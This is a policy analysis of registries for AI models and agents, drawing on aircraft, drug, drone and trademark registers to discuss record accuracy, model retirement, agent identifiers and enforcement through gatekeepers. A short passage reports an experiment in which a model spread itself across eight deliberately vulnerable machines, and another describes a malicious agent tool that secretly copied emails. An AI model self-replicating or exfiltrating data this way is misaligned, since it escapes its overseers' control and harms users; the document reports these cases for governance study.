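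Since 2017, drug firms have had to update each listing during the year or certify in the autumn that it is unchanged. One certification can cover all of a firm's unchanged drugs. The FDA's *Drugs Intended for Human Use That Are Improperly Listed* (2019) announced that the agency would start inactivating entries that nobody had updated or certified each January, and entries naming a factory that was no longer registered each July. The agency had inactivated more than 50,000 entries by February 2020.

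Inactivation removes the drug from the public directory and can cause trouble with reimbursement, Arora warns firms in *Data Inactivation*. A firm still selling the drug can restore its entry within a day or two by filing a correct one. In 2025 FDA notices led firms to correct more than 5,000 entries, and the agency inactivated another 10,922, according to its *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Thousands of entries still go stale each year, even after the big clean-up.

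These figures count missed deadlines, so they leave out any false entries that firms certified on time. The FDA refuses certification for any listing in which it has already found an error. An audit like the trademark office's would show how many certified entries are wrong. The benefit might be modest, though. RAPS reported that when the clean-up began, the FDA's acting head said outdated listings had not caused any public health consequences.

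### How quickly a record goes out of date

Suppose a fact on the register changes at random, λ times a year on average, and the registrant corrects the entry only when renewing it every *T* years. The chance that the entry is still right *t* years after a renewal is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over the whole period between renewals gives:

share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

The rates of change in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the difference between a slow-moving record and a fast-moving one.

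| Assumed rate of change | Renewal every | Average share out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years, such as an aircraft's owner | 3 years | 14% |
| Once in ten years | 7 years | 28% |
| Twice a year, such as the weights behind a model's name | 2 years | 75% |
| Twice a year | 6 months | 37% |
| Twice a year | 1 month | 8% |

The FAA's forecasts are lower, at 5.7 per cent for a three-year term and 21.7 per cent for a seven-year term. The first corresponds to a change about every 25 years and the second to one about every 14, so the agency seems to have assumed that records go wrong faster when owners have longer to neglect them. The formula also underestimates the share of wrong entries, because it assumes that every renewal makes the entry correct, and the trademark audits show that many don't.

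For a model that changes twice a year, renewal alone is an inefficient way to keep the record accurate. Reducing the chance that its entry is out of date to 8 per cent would take twelve filings a year, most of which would report no change. A duty to report each change within 15 days would achieve the same accuracy with two filings a year, because the entry would be wrong only if a change had happened in the previous 15 days. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−2 × 15/365), or about 8 per cent. A three-day deadline would reduce it to below 2 per cent.

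A duty to report events as they happen is weak because registrants ignore it. The aircraft register relied mainly on such duties before 2010, and so did the drug directory before 2017. An AI registry would have some advantages, since it would cover few companies and officials could follow up when a developer announced a release. But people outside the company may not notice an unannounced change of weights, such as the one in the Atlas example. If developers reported three of every four changes immediately and never reported the fourth, each entry would have an unreported change every two years on average. Unless later filings corrected them, about 37 per cent of entries would be out of date under a two-year renewal and 12 per cent under a six-month one. The registry should rely mainly on event reports and use renewal to catch the changes that developers fail to report.

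### New York's two years and the proposed six months

New York combines the two methods, but only for facts about the company. Its two-year term alone would be too long for a private laboratory that takes on new investors every year. The duty to renew sooner after a transfer or a material change should make up for this, but the section, as published by the New York State Senate, does not define "material" or set a filing deadline. Drug firms get 30 days to update contact details, and the office could set a similar deadline in its instructions for the form.

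New York asks for three contacts, which protects against contact details going out of date with little effort. If a quarter of such people change jobs each year, and they leave independently, each has a 44 per cent chance of having left after two years, but the chance that all three have left is only about 8 per cent.

The twice-yearly confirmation proposed by McKernon and colleagues covers the facts that change fastest, including computing use, evaluations and monitoring after release. It is much better suited to models than a two-year term, but a change made just after one confirmation could go unrecorded for nearly six months unless it was big enough to need a full filing. A registry could combine New York's triggers with their record. The short entry suggested earlier for each new set of weights would be due within a few days of the change, and a named employee would confirm the whole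 record every six months. (Credentials for AI agents may need to expire much sooner.)

Officials should also check a few confirmations each year by asking for deployment logs, which show when the company deployed each set of weights. As in a trademark audit, one wrong answer would lead officials to ask about the company's other models. There are so few registrants that every company could expect a check every year or two, whereas the trademark office opens only about 4,500 audits a year.

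### Taking a model off the register

Something can remain in use after its entry is removed from a registry. Under its 2010 rule, the FAA keeps a cancelled aircraft number out of use for five years because the old aircraft may still be flying. This also helps the police spot unregistered aircraft. Expiry of a registration does not change who owns the aircraft or affect a lender's claim on it, and the records of every aircraft ever registered remain available.

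If a developer has published a model's weights, removing the model from the registry does not recall them. Thousands of people may have copies, and some will have fine-tuned them or posted them elsewhere. Under a law like the one Hadfield and her colleagues proposed, which would forbid the use of unregistered models, removal could immediately make a hospital running its own copy a lawbreaker. It would stop honest users but not people using the model for fraud, and officials investigating that fraud would lose the public record of the model's hash, parent and developer.

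A registry should therefore change an entry's status but keep its contents. "Withdrawn" could mean that the developer no longer serves the model, "suspended" that officials have ordered it out of use, and "lapsed" that the developer failed to confirm the entry. Customers need separate labels because a lapse may be only a clerical failure, while a suspension may mean that the model is dangerous. If the model's weights are public, the entry should also note that copies remain in circulation.

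The FDA distinguishes inactivation from discontinuation in a similar way. A firm that stops selling a drug must report that it has stopped, even if the agency has already inactivated the listing, and the end date it gives should match the expiry date of the last batch. For a model that customers reach over the internet, the equivalent date is when the developer cuts off the last customer. A model with public weights has no such date, since a copy made today will still work in ten years, so its entry should stay open, with a current contact, for as long as the developer exists.

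If a developer closes, somebody else has to take over responsibility for its registry entries. Firms that had closed accounted for 13 per cent of the dead drug entries, and some AI developers will fail too. Their weights may be among their most valuable assets, and a buyer could put them back into service under another name. New York's trigger for a transfer of ownership would cover a sale to another large frontier developer, but a buyer that had never trained a frontier model would not have to file anything. A registry could require a developer that is closing to report who will hold the weights, or that it has destroyed them, and could refuse to mark a model as retired until it has that information.

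Retired models also need records because harm can come to light late. Someone may discover in 2030 that a model withdrawn in 2027 wrote insecure code for a payroll system. To investigate, officials would need to know which weights were in service when the code was written and whether the developer still has them. The entry should therefore give the model's dates of service, its successor and whether the company has kept a copy of the weights. Most of this fits in a few lines and could stay public permanently. Storing the weights costs little, but it gives the company another copy to guard against theft. A fixed period for keeping them, such as the five years for which New York requires developers to keep their unredacted documents, would therefore be more reasonable than a permanent duty.

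Registries also need a procedure for lapses that protects people who depend on an entry. Before inactivating a drug's listing, the FDA asks its drug shortage staff to review the list and gives the firm two to three weeks' notice. An AI registry should find out who uses a model before changing its status over a paperwork failure. If the model poses an immediate danger, officials should be able to suspend the entry first and check for users afterwards.

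## Registering AI agents

A company can start thousands of AI agents in a minute, have them send messages and place orders across the internet, and shut them down the same evening. The closest established registry, though not an exact match, is the one for small drones. Drones are cheap and numerous, and when one causes trouble, the person responsible is usually out of sight. The United States has required drone owners to register since 2015 and now also requires most drones to broadcast an identifier in flight. Some evidence is available on how many people comply and how useful the system is to the police.

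### Small drones and Remote ID

Under the FAA's 2015 rule, a hobbyist registered once as an owner and put the same number on every drone he owned, while commercial operators had to register each drone separately. Hobbyists gave a name and addresses and paid $5, and anyone who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the spring of 2017, according to *That Won't Fly*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

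In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the FAA's registration rule as it applied to hobbyists. A 2012 act had forbidden the agency to make any rule "regarding a model aircraft", and John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. The FAA argued that federal law had always required aircraft to be registered and that it had merely stopped overlooking the small ones. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for the court that the agency had never applied that law to model aircraft and was now imposing new fees, forms and penalties on people who had never had to deal with it. Congress soon restored the rule, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) noted in a later case. A regulator that tried to bring AI agents under a law written for something else, such as AI developers, would invite the same objection.

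A number painted on a drone does not help someone watching it from the ground, so the FAA added the Remote ID rule, which it has enforced since March 2024. Most drones must broadcast an identifier by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with their position, speed and either the operator's location or the take-off point. The FAA first proposed sending the data over the internet as well, but dropped that part because it proved harder than expected.

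The broadcast includes a number but no name. The FAA keeps the names in a register closed to the public, and GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that police had trouble getting them. An officer with a drone's number had to ask one of the FAA's 25 liaison agents for the name, and the agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this process with GAO said it would significantly delay their response. The local forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, though they were not a representative sample.

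The FAA has since built a system that lets authorised users query the register directly, according to GAO's updates. The Justice Department chose not to take part. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its plans for a police app by August 2025, but GAO still lists its related recommendation as open.

Many drones do not broadcast. Researchers working with the FAA collected 4.6 million data points from more than 6,000 flights. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting, and that sensors picked up the signal reliably only within a mile. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who helped to challenge the 2015 rule, counted 4,612 registered aircraft from four manufacturers that appeared not to comply with the broadcasting rule,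 or 62 per cent of those makers' total. The firm suspects that many owners do not know about the rule.

Even this patchy broadcast data has been useful to officials. The researchers compared it with the FAA's records of permission to fly in controlled airspace and found that many high flights had no recorded permission. A follow-on study, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, again found a significant share of flights above the local height limits. Remote ID is much less useful to someone who wants to complain about one particular drone, because the drone has to be broadcasting, a receiver has to be in range, and an official has to match its number to a name in time.

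### Copies, forks and mergers

Unlike a drone, software is not a single object in a single place, and there is a great deal of it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite the internet company Cloudflare, which reported in July that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700 per cent. They want identifiers that would work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds or for 20 years.

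The most basic problem is that agents can be copied. An agent usually proves its identity with a secret key. If its operator clones both the agent and the key, a registry cannot tell which copy placed an order. Operators can also fork an agent into two versions that start from the same state and diverge as each collects its own memories and instructions, so a good record from before the fork is weak evidence about either version. If two agents later merge, combining their knowledge and permissions, the registry needs a rule about whose identity continues. An agent can also start helper agents and give them part of its job. If the registry lists only the first agent, it will have no entry for a helper that causes harm.

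Some agents may have no owner to register them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave an openly available model a network of eight machines that they had made trivially easy to break into. In four of five trials, the model spread to all eight. Nobody would register such copies, and a criminal who wanted to stay anonymous would not register his agents either.

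Hadfield and colleagues point out that the OpenAI agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face could eventually be traced to the company even without a registry. They expect later attacks to be harder to attribute. A registry would help mainly in the many cases where an agent belongs to a legitimate business that has made a mistake and the injured party does not know which business.

### Identifiers from the operator or a domain name

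In the simplest arrangement, the deployer, the company that runs an agent, issues its identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one running copy, such as a single chat session. The paper compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type. The deployer would attach the identifier to the messages the instance sends. A recipient could use it to look up the system's safety certificates or past incidents, and to learn whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper suggested that identifiers are most justified for systems that make payments or contact people. The weakness is that the arrangement depends on the deployer being honest and staying in business.

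Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme, which came out of a workshop of 25 people in August 2026, where an agent registers with an independent registry and names its principal, the person or company it acts for. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier that is meaningless on its own, like a car's number plate, and a harmed party can ask the registry to trace it. A fuller "agent profile" would list the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, and what the agent may do and on whose authority. The other party to a transaction could ignore this information for a small purchase or demand most of it before a large transfer. A neutral holder would keep the sensitive parts and release them only through legal process.

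The identifiers are also "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. This prevents those parties from piecing together a customer's purchases. But two victims of the same agent could not discover the connection by comparing identifiers, so the registry would have to look for patterns in complaints. Hadfield and colleagues stress that industry could start without a new law or agency. The drone figures suggest that a voluntary scheme would have a hard time reaching even half of agents unless the parties they deal with insisted on registration.

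The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, builds on internet domain names. In the version developed by GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, a company proves that it controls a domain such as example.com and receives a certificate that ties the agent's name and version number to a key. Anyone can look up the agent and check that whoever is contacting them holds the key. Each new version needs a new registration, and the issuer can revoke a certificate and record the revocation in a public log. The domain system handles a very large number of names because the owner of example.com can create any number of names beneath it without asking the central registry.

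Proving control of a domain does little to establish who someone is, however. A fraudster can spend a few dollars on a name that resembles a bank's and get a genuine certificate for it. Websites have the same problem, and most phishing sites now have valid certificates.

### Identities tied to scarce hardware

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, tries to make identities expensive to create. His proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A single worldwide registry operator would issue every identifier, and competing registrars would enrol the agents, much as registrars sell domain names today.

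To enrol at the highest level, an agent must prove that it controls a security chip built into a computer, and the chip's manufacturer must vouch for it. A plug-in security token also qualifies. Each chip or token can only ever support one identity, even after the agent retires, so somebody who wants a thousand top-level identities must buy a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware can enrol at lower levels, down to one that requires only a software key, and each credential shows the level. Keys at the lower levels cost almost nothing to create, so those levels offer no protection against mass registration.

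Anyone could look up an identity's status, registrar and history, but not the operator's contact details, because Drake keeps those out of the central record and lets registrars decide whether to collect them. Someone who had lost money to an agent could find out that it had cheated others but might not learn who owned it.

Drake objects to the way a domain owner can lose a name through suspension, so only the agent can retire its identity, and no registrar, registry operator or governing body can revoke it. The governing body can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but that affects all the registrar's agents, and each can move to another registrar. Websites can still refuse an agent, and the credentials that agents present would last only about five minutes. But a court could not stop an individual fraudulent agent by ordering the registry to remove it.

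Drake drew on trademark and domain disputes when designing handles, the readable names that agents may adopt alongside their official identifiers. If somebody wins a dispute over a handle, the registry permanently retires it instead of awarding it to the winner, so squatters have nothing to sell. The official identifiers are twenty random consonants, and the system discards any with a noticeable pattern so that nobody registers thousands of agents hoping for an attractive one.

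The system is at an early stage. The only registrar Drake names is his own company, 1id.com, and he also runs both services he lists as accepting its credentials. The trial registry can create and check entries but cannot yet transfer or retire them. He has tried enrolment at the highest level only as a proof of concept, on four chips.

### Open registers and what fills them

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that went live in January 2026, has no registrar. Anyone with an Ethereum account can create an entry, which is a digital token pointing to a file that describes the agent. A second register collects feedback from the agent's customers, and a third records checks on its work. Everything is public. Only the token's owner can change the entry, and no authority can remove it.

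The feedback register is easy to manipulate. An agent's owner is not allowed to review it, but can do so from any number of other accounts. According to the standard, fake accounts can inflate a reputation, and users are left to decide whose reviews to count. The standard also includes a warning that nothing in the system guarantees that an agent does what its file describes. Because the token can be transferred, a buyer can acquire an agent's good record and attach it to different software.

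The main register for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists tool servers, the programs through which agents send email, search databases or use other services. A publisher must prove that it controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which stops a stranger from publishing under a company's name. The register is open for anyone to read and stores only descriptions of the servers, not their code. Its maintainers do not test tools before listing them, but they remove spam, impersonators and malicious entries after somebody reports them.

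Unofficial directories of these servers appeared earlier and have fewer controls. Researchers who crawled six of them in 2025 found only 8,401 valid projects among 17,630 entries. Many of the rest were duplicates, dead links or empty projects, so a directory's size is a poor guide to how many working tools it contains. The FDA's drug list had the same problem before its clean-up, and for a similar reason. Listing in the directories is free, and nobody has to remove abandoned entries.

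A check at registration would not have caught postmark-mcp, the best-known malicious tool for agents. The package let agents send email and worked normally for fifteen versions. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that the next version, from the same publisher, contained one added line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. A register that records each version, as the Agent Name Service does, would at least help users find out whether they had installed the malicious one.

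| System | Who issues the identifier | What the agent or its owner proves | Who can look it up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' identifiers | The deployer | That the deployer vouches for it | Parties dealing with the agent | The deployer stops the instance |
| Hadfield and colleagues' scheme | An independent registry | That a named principal stands behind it | Anyone can confirm it exists; details need permission or legal process | Left to the registries |
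| Agent Name Service | A certificate issuer | Control of a domain name and a key | Anyone | The issuer revokes the certificate |
| Drake's system | One worldwide registry, through registrars | Control of a chip, token or software key | Anyone, without the operator's details | Only the agent can retire it |
| ERC-8004 | A program on the blockchain | Control of an Ethereum account | Anyone | No authority can remove it |
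| MCP registry | The registry, under a name the publisher controls | Control of an account or domain | Anyone | Maintainers remove it |

Only the scheme from Hadfield and colleagues would always lead to a legally responsible person. The other systems establish that a key, account or domain is the same one as before, which helps build a reputation but may not identify anyone a victim could sue.

### Proposals to make registration law

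In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to analyze AI agents. He argues for more visibility into what agents do and for liability rules suited to them. He also identifies a perverse incentive in US law. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent according to how well each could have prevented the harm and can afford to put it right. A court can do this only if it knows who played each part, which identifiers would help to establish.

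*Agents, Inc.* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registration scheme modelled on company law, with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and a rating of its autonomy. In return, the deployer receives legal protections as an incentive to register. Full registration adds a surety bond to cover claims and an agreed procedure for settling disputes.

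Werbach's approach directly addresses the main failure of drone registration, which is that owners gain little by complying. But any protection for deployers leaves the people their agents harm worse off, unless the bond is large enough to make up for it. The tradeoff is worse at the standard level, where deployers get the protection without posting a bond.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, sets out the most demanding proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every agent that does anything consequential would have an entry tying it to an identified legal person and to machine-readable documents defining its authority. Software would check each significant act against those documents and block it or refer it to a human if it fell outside them. If an agent created a helper, the helper would get an entry beneath the agent's and could never have more authority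 than the agent. The responsible person could revoke an agent's authority by cancelling its credential, and the software would then refuse its acts.

The government or an independent body it accredits would run the register, but an AI company or deployer could not. The register would hold little beyond identities and a record of which documents apply. Vendors could supply competing versions of the software, but they would all rely on whoever maintains the underlying protocols, at present their developer, Nooriam, for specifications and certification. A government should settle who controls the protocols before making them compulsory.

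AULA could prevent some harmful acts, whereas the bond in Werbach's scheme only pays for them afterwards. But this works only if someone foresees the act when writing the documents and the checking software interprets the documents correctly. The paper also predicts that harm will fall in proportion to the share of agents registered. That is probably too optimistic, because careful companies will register first and fraudsters last, so registering half of all agents would remove much less than half of the harm. The paper lists testing the design in practice among its open questions.

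### What governments have done so far

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no digital identity scheme now in force covers AI agents. The EU's database includes only agents sold for the high-risk uses the EU has listed. Vietnam has gone furthest towards a general requirement. A draft law presented to its National Assembly in October 2026 would give software and digital services electronic identities that can be linked to their owners or lawful managers. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents.

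In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for comment, which considers adapting the login and authorisation standards that businesses already use. NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot order anyone to register, but its work could settle which identifiers a later law would require.

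Other legislators are considering whether an agent could run a company. Hadfield and colleagues describe a bill before Argentina's Congress, backed by President Javier Milei, for a type of company that humans would own and agents alone would operate. Delaware has a similar proposal. Such companies would appear in an ordinary company register, but limited liability would protect their owners, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could escape responsibility by shifting it to an agent. The aircraft registry already has trouble finding the people behind shell companies run by humans.

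### Ten thousand agents for a day

Suppose a storm closes a port, and Marlow, a freight broker, needs to rebook thousands of containers. It hires Tessel, a software company, to run 10,000 agents on Tessel's servers for one day. One agent mistakenly cancels another company's cold-store booking, and $80,000 worth of fish spoils. By midnight Tessel has shut down all the agents. Marlow is the owner, in the sense that the agents acted for it, and Tessel is the deployer.

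Under registration by instance, the registry has 10,000 entries, each listing the agent's start and end times, Tessel, Marlow and the agent's parent if it had one. The cold store finds the identifier in its records, and the fish company learns which agent cancelled the booking and for whom. This is the best result for the victim if every agent had its own key. If Tessel cloned all the agents from one template, including the key, the identifier matches all 10,000.

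A computer can easily store 10,000 entries, but nobody could check them. If a thousand companies each submitted that many on one day, the registry would receive ten million entries, more than all the US trademark applications from 1985 to 2016. Drake's highest level would be far too expensive for work like this. At an assumed $30 for a security token, 10,000 identities would cost $300,000, and the tokens could never be reused for other identities. Tessel would enrol its agents at one of the lower levels, where new identities are almost free.

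If the law requires deployers to register, Tessel has a single entry and its agents all show Tessel's number. The fish company can identify Tessel from that number but needs Tessel's logs to learn that the agent was working for Marlow. If Tessel has deleted the logs, or is abroad and ignores the request, the fish company can't trace the agent to Marlow.

Registration by owner works like the single number that covers all of a hobbyist's drones. Marlow has one entry, so the fish company knows by the next morning whom to sue, but not which agent was at fault or why. Marlow will probably blame Tessel's software. To divide the loss as Kolt proposes, a court would have to decide whether Tessel could have stopped its agents from cancelling other people's bookings, which also requires Tessel's logs.

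| Registration by | Entries | What the victim learns from the register | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 10,000 | Which agent acted, who ran it and for whom | Proof that no other copy had the same key |
| Deployer | 1 | Tessel | Tessel's logs, to find Marlow and the agent |
| Owner | 1 | Marlow | Tessel's logs, to find the agent and the cause |

The drug directory suggests a way to combine them. The FDA lists products, and manufacturers number their own batches and keep the records that make a recall possible. Similarly, a deployer could register once and then issue its own signed identifier to each instance without filing anything. It would have to log the customer, parent agent, model version and permissions behind every identifier, and keep the log for a fixed period. Tessel would then have one entry and 10,000 identifiers, and the cold store could prove that the identifier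 came from Tessel.

The duty to answer enquiries matters more than the form of the number. Aircraft owners have five business days to supply details of a flight, which would be soon enough for the fish company. Five days would be far too long if the agent were still cancelling bookings, so the entry should also give a contact who can stop the agent at any hour. Police waited two days for a drone owner's name because the FAA built its drone register before it built a way to search it.

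Owners need entries of their own only when they run agents without a deployer such as Tessel. Many of these owners will be individuals using an agent on a laptop to sort email or compare prices. Requiring them all to register would probably lead to the same poor compliance as among drone hobbyists. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking for more than an identifier before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials. It would also be sensible to require individuals to register before their agents do any of these things.

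## Checks and penalties that give registration force

Registration rules seem to work best where a gatekeeper, a third party whose service the registrant needs, turns away anyone who is not registered. An aircraft owner has to satisfy insurers and lenders as well as the FAA, and a drug importer has to satisfy officials at the port. A hobbyist, by contrast, can usually fly an unregistered drone because hardly anyone asks for the registration number. But gatekeepers also give people a reason to fake registrations.

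### How one ruling grounded hundreds of aircraft

An aircraft must carry both its airworthiness and registration certificates, according to an FAA legal interpretation, so even a well-maintained aircraft can't fly if its registration has lapsed. Under *49 USC 46306* (OpenJurist), knowingly flying an unregistered private aircraft can bring three years in prison, or five if the offence is connected with drug trafficking. The authorities may seize the aircraft without charging anyone.

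Most aircraft owners have more everyday reasons to keep their registration accurate, such as getting insurance claims paid on time. Veronie (2020), in *Aircraft Registration, Title and Insurance*, explains that the insurer Avemco checks the FAA's record when a client makes a claim, to confirm that it is defending the right party and paying the legal owner. If the record and the policy name different owners, payment may be late.

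In January 2026 the FAA grounded hundreds of aircraft by declaring invalid all the registration certificates of Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc. (SACI), which held the aircraft in trust for Americans and foreigners. According to the FAA (2026), SACI had not met the citizenship rules for trustees when it applied. AVweb's *FAA Action Grounds Hundreds of N-Registered Aircraft* put the number of aircraft at more than 700, and another count exceeded 800. SACI disputes the decision and says it relied on earlier legal advice.

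The FAA objected to the trustee, not to the condition of the aircraft, but the owners still had to stop flying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's notice, *FAA Orders Surrender of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy*, warned lenders that their collateral might lose value and operators that flying could trigger insurance exclusions. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Alert* (2026) told owners not to fly and said the invalid certificates might affect their compulsory insurance. Owners who filed new documents could fly within the continental United States while they waited, but aircraft abroad could not fly until the FAA confirmed the new registration.

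Insurers and lenders had presumably accepted the same entries until the FAA acted. They check that an entry exists and matches their own paperwork, not that the trustee was eligible. Gatekeepers are good at making sure that an entry exists but often miss false ones, and when the registry finds a mistake, they pass the consequences on to people who did not make it. If an AI registry suspended a model over its developer's paperwork, the hospitals and banks using that model would be harmed in the same way. The registry should therefore copy the FAA's temporary permission and let customers keep using the model while the developer corrects the filing.

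### Drugs and devices at the border

By 2006 the FDA had never punished a firm just for an unlisted drug, but it can refuse the goods at the border. FDA's *Shipment Admissibility* explains that a drug may be misbranded if its maker has not registered and listed it, and that the agency may refuse misbranded drugs. One of the FDA's refusal codes is "NOT LISTED". Under a statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency also gives customs a list of registered plants and asks for samples of drugs and devices from any other plant. According to FDA's *Import Refusals*, the importer has 90 days to hand back refused goods or may forfeit money from its customs bond, and a refusal is final unless the FDA made an error.

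The check on medical devices is more precise. *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration “Certificates”* (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes how customs brokers submit a registration number and a listing number with a shipment. The FDA's import system and port staff check that the two numbers are valid, belong together and fit the product, so a seller cannot get through by copying just any number from the public database.

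A valid registration number does not prove that the factory behind it exists. Every month, the FDA's China office therefore contacts newly registered Chinese facilities to confirm that their addresses are correct, that they make medical devices, and that they intend to ship to the United States. An AI registry could divide the work the same way, with software checking numbers continuously and a few officials checking the entries behind them.

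### Amazon and the surge in trademark filings

American law protects unregistered trademarks on much the same terms as registered ones, so in the past many small businesses did not register. Registration brings extra help from gatekeepers such as customs officers, who will seize counterfeit imports for owners who have recorded their registered marks with them. Amazon, which controls about half of US online retail, offers more help through its Brand Registry, described in *Amazon's Quiet Overhaul of the Trademark System*. Since 2017, sellers with registered marks have been able to have infringing listings removed within hours, without a court order, and have appeared more prominently in search results. By 2021, more than 700,000 brands worldwide had joined. Since about 2023, sellers have been able to join with only a pending trademark application.

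First-time filers now submit about 200,000 trademark applications a year, up from about 100,000 in 2015. Applications for "nonsense marks" such as XUFFBV and LXCJZY rose from almost none to more than 20,000 a year. These marks are easy to register because they describe nothing, and sellers whose customers find products through Amazon's search have little need for a memorable name. The trademark office now takes an average of 8.5 months to send its first response, up from less than five in early 2021, so applicants who have nothing to do with Amazon also wait longer.

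*Amazon’s Quiet Overhaul of the Trademark System* accepts that other factors may have contributed. One is Chinese subsidies. Shenzhen and other cities paid applicants more for a US filing than it cost, according to JD Supra's *2021 Trends in Trademarks*. Subsidies explain why someone would file for a brand that doesn't exist, but they don't explain well the growth in filings by sellers who do business on Amazon. Amazon and the subsidies probably both mattered, and no one has separated their effects.

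Some filers used the system to attack other sellers. One American company had sold home organisers on Amazon for years under the name SAGANIZER without registering it. A Chinese company registered the name, using a photograph of the American product as its proof of use, and then persuaded Amazon to remove some of the American company's listings. A federal court granted the American company a preliminary injunction. Amazon has sued other filers, including one it accuses of making almost 4,000 removal requests in a few months. It says it has removed 5,000 false brands.

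Amazon also enforces some entries more broadly than the trademark office intended. An applicant can often register a descriptive phrase in a distinctive typeface, which gives rights over the design but not the words. Amazon compares only the text, so the owner may be able to block rivals from using the words themselves.

The USPTO has responded with mass cancellations, such as the 52,000 entries it terminated in August 2025. It also deactivated the filing firm's accounts and blocked its payments, according to IP Finance's *Decluttering the US Trademark Register from Fraudulent Filings*. USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026) reported 11 more orders in six months, aimed at about 10,500 filings. The terminated entries and these filings together equal about a tenth of the applications in one recent year.

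Sanctions do not always stop a firm. *USPTO Sanctions Chinese Law Firm for Fraud* (Gehman, 2021) reports an order against Shenzhen Huanyee over more than 15,000 submissions. *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a new case against the same firm over more than 19,000. Unless most of those date from before 2021, the first order did not stop the firm.

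Amazon prompted so many bad trademark filings because it rewarded sellers for registering, including by giving them power over other sellers. A port inspector gives registrants no reward beyond letting their goods through. A gatekeeper for AI should likewise ask for an entry where the law requires one, and should not rank registered models higher in search results or let their developers remove competitors.

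### Who could check an AI model

McKernon and colleagues would make business customers the main gatekeepers by requiring them to check that a model is registered. They compare this with the duty on banks to verify customers and on pharmacies to check that a prescriber has a licence. The approach is attractive because it needs few inspectors. Fines would range from small fixed sums for minor breaches to a substantial percentage of annual turnover for large organisations. McKernon and colleagues would not pursue ordinary members of the public, and would give businesses 6 to 12 months to learn about the duty.

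A pharmacist knows that every prescriber needs a licence, but a company that searches the AI register for a model and finds nothing cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model falls below the registration threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large clients a contractual guarantee that they have complied with the registration law. The law should let customers rely on that guarantee and punish developers who give a false one.

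Cloud providers could check earlier, before a model exists. On the assumptions used for Northlight (10^15 operations a second per chip, at 40 per cent of capacity), 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for three months. A provider renting out that many chips knows its customer and could ask for a registration number before supplying them. But a customer might divide the work among providers, and some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside provider could refuse them.

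App stores have less information to check, because most apps send requests to a model on someone else's server and Apple or Google would have to take the app maker's word for which model it was. AI services offered through a website don't go through an app store. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face could compare the hash of an uploaded file with those in the register, though a converted copy wouldn't match. The site could also ask anyone uploading a very large model for its registration number or its parent model's.

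Public buyers are the only group that EU law has already made gatekeepers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. The authority will normally look for the provider's entry anyway, because it must also register its own use. The duty does not cover frontier models and, for the listed uses, begins only in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Commission's pilot database is not yet very useful to buyers. The European Commission's *Deployments* page showed 22 entries in August 2026, and they look like test data. A product called "VisionAI 3000" appears under the names of Vienna, the police in The Hague and "Demo Deployer".

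New York's law does not require customers to check the published list of registrants, but any bank or state agency could make being on the list a condition of its contracts. Public purchasing is probably the easiest place to start in the United States, because an agency can refuse to buy even if it has no power to punish anyone.

### Foreign and openly published models

Customs can stop a shipment of drugs but not a foreign developer's sale of online access to its model. New York's ban applies to foreign companies whose models operate in the state, but a fine may be impossible to collect from one with no assets in the country. Its local customers and cloud providers are easier to reach, so a duty on these gatekeepers may be the only part of a registration law that works against such a company.

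Registration is harder to enforce for models with openly published weights, because a business can download a foreign model and run it on its own machines without dealing with the developer. If the law forbade the use of unregistered models, a foreign developer that ignored the register would put every local user in breach, and those users could not file the developer's information themselves. One remedy would be to treat the first company that offers the model commercially in the country as its importer. That company could register the model's source, its hash and a local contact. It would not know how the developer trained the model, so the entry would lack that information, but officials would have someone to call. The rule would not cover people who run the model at home.

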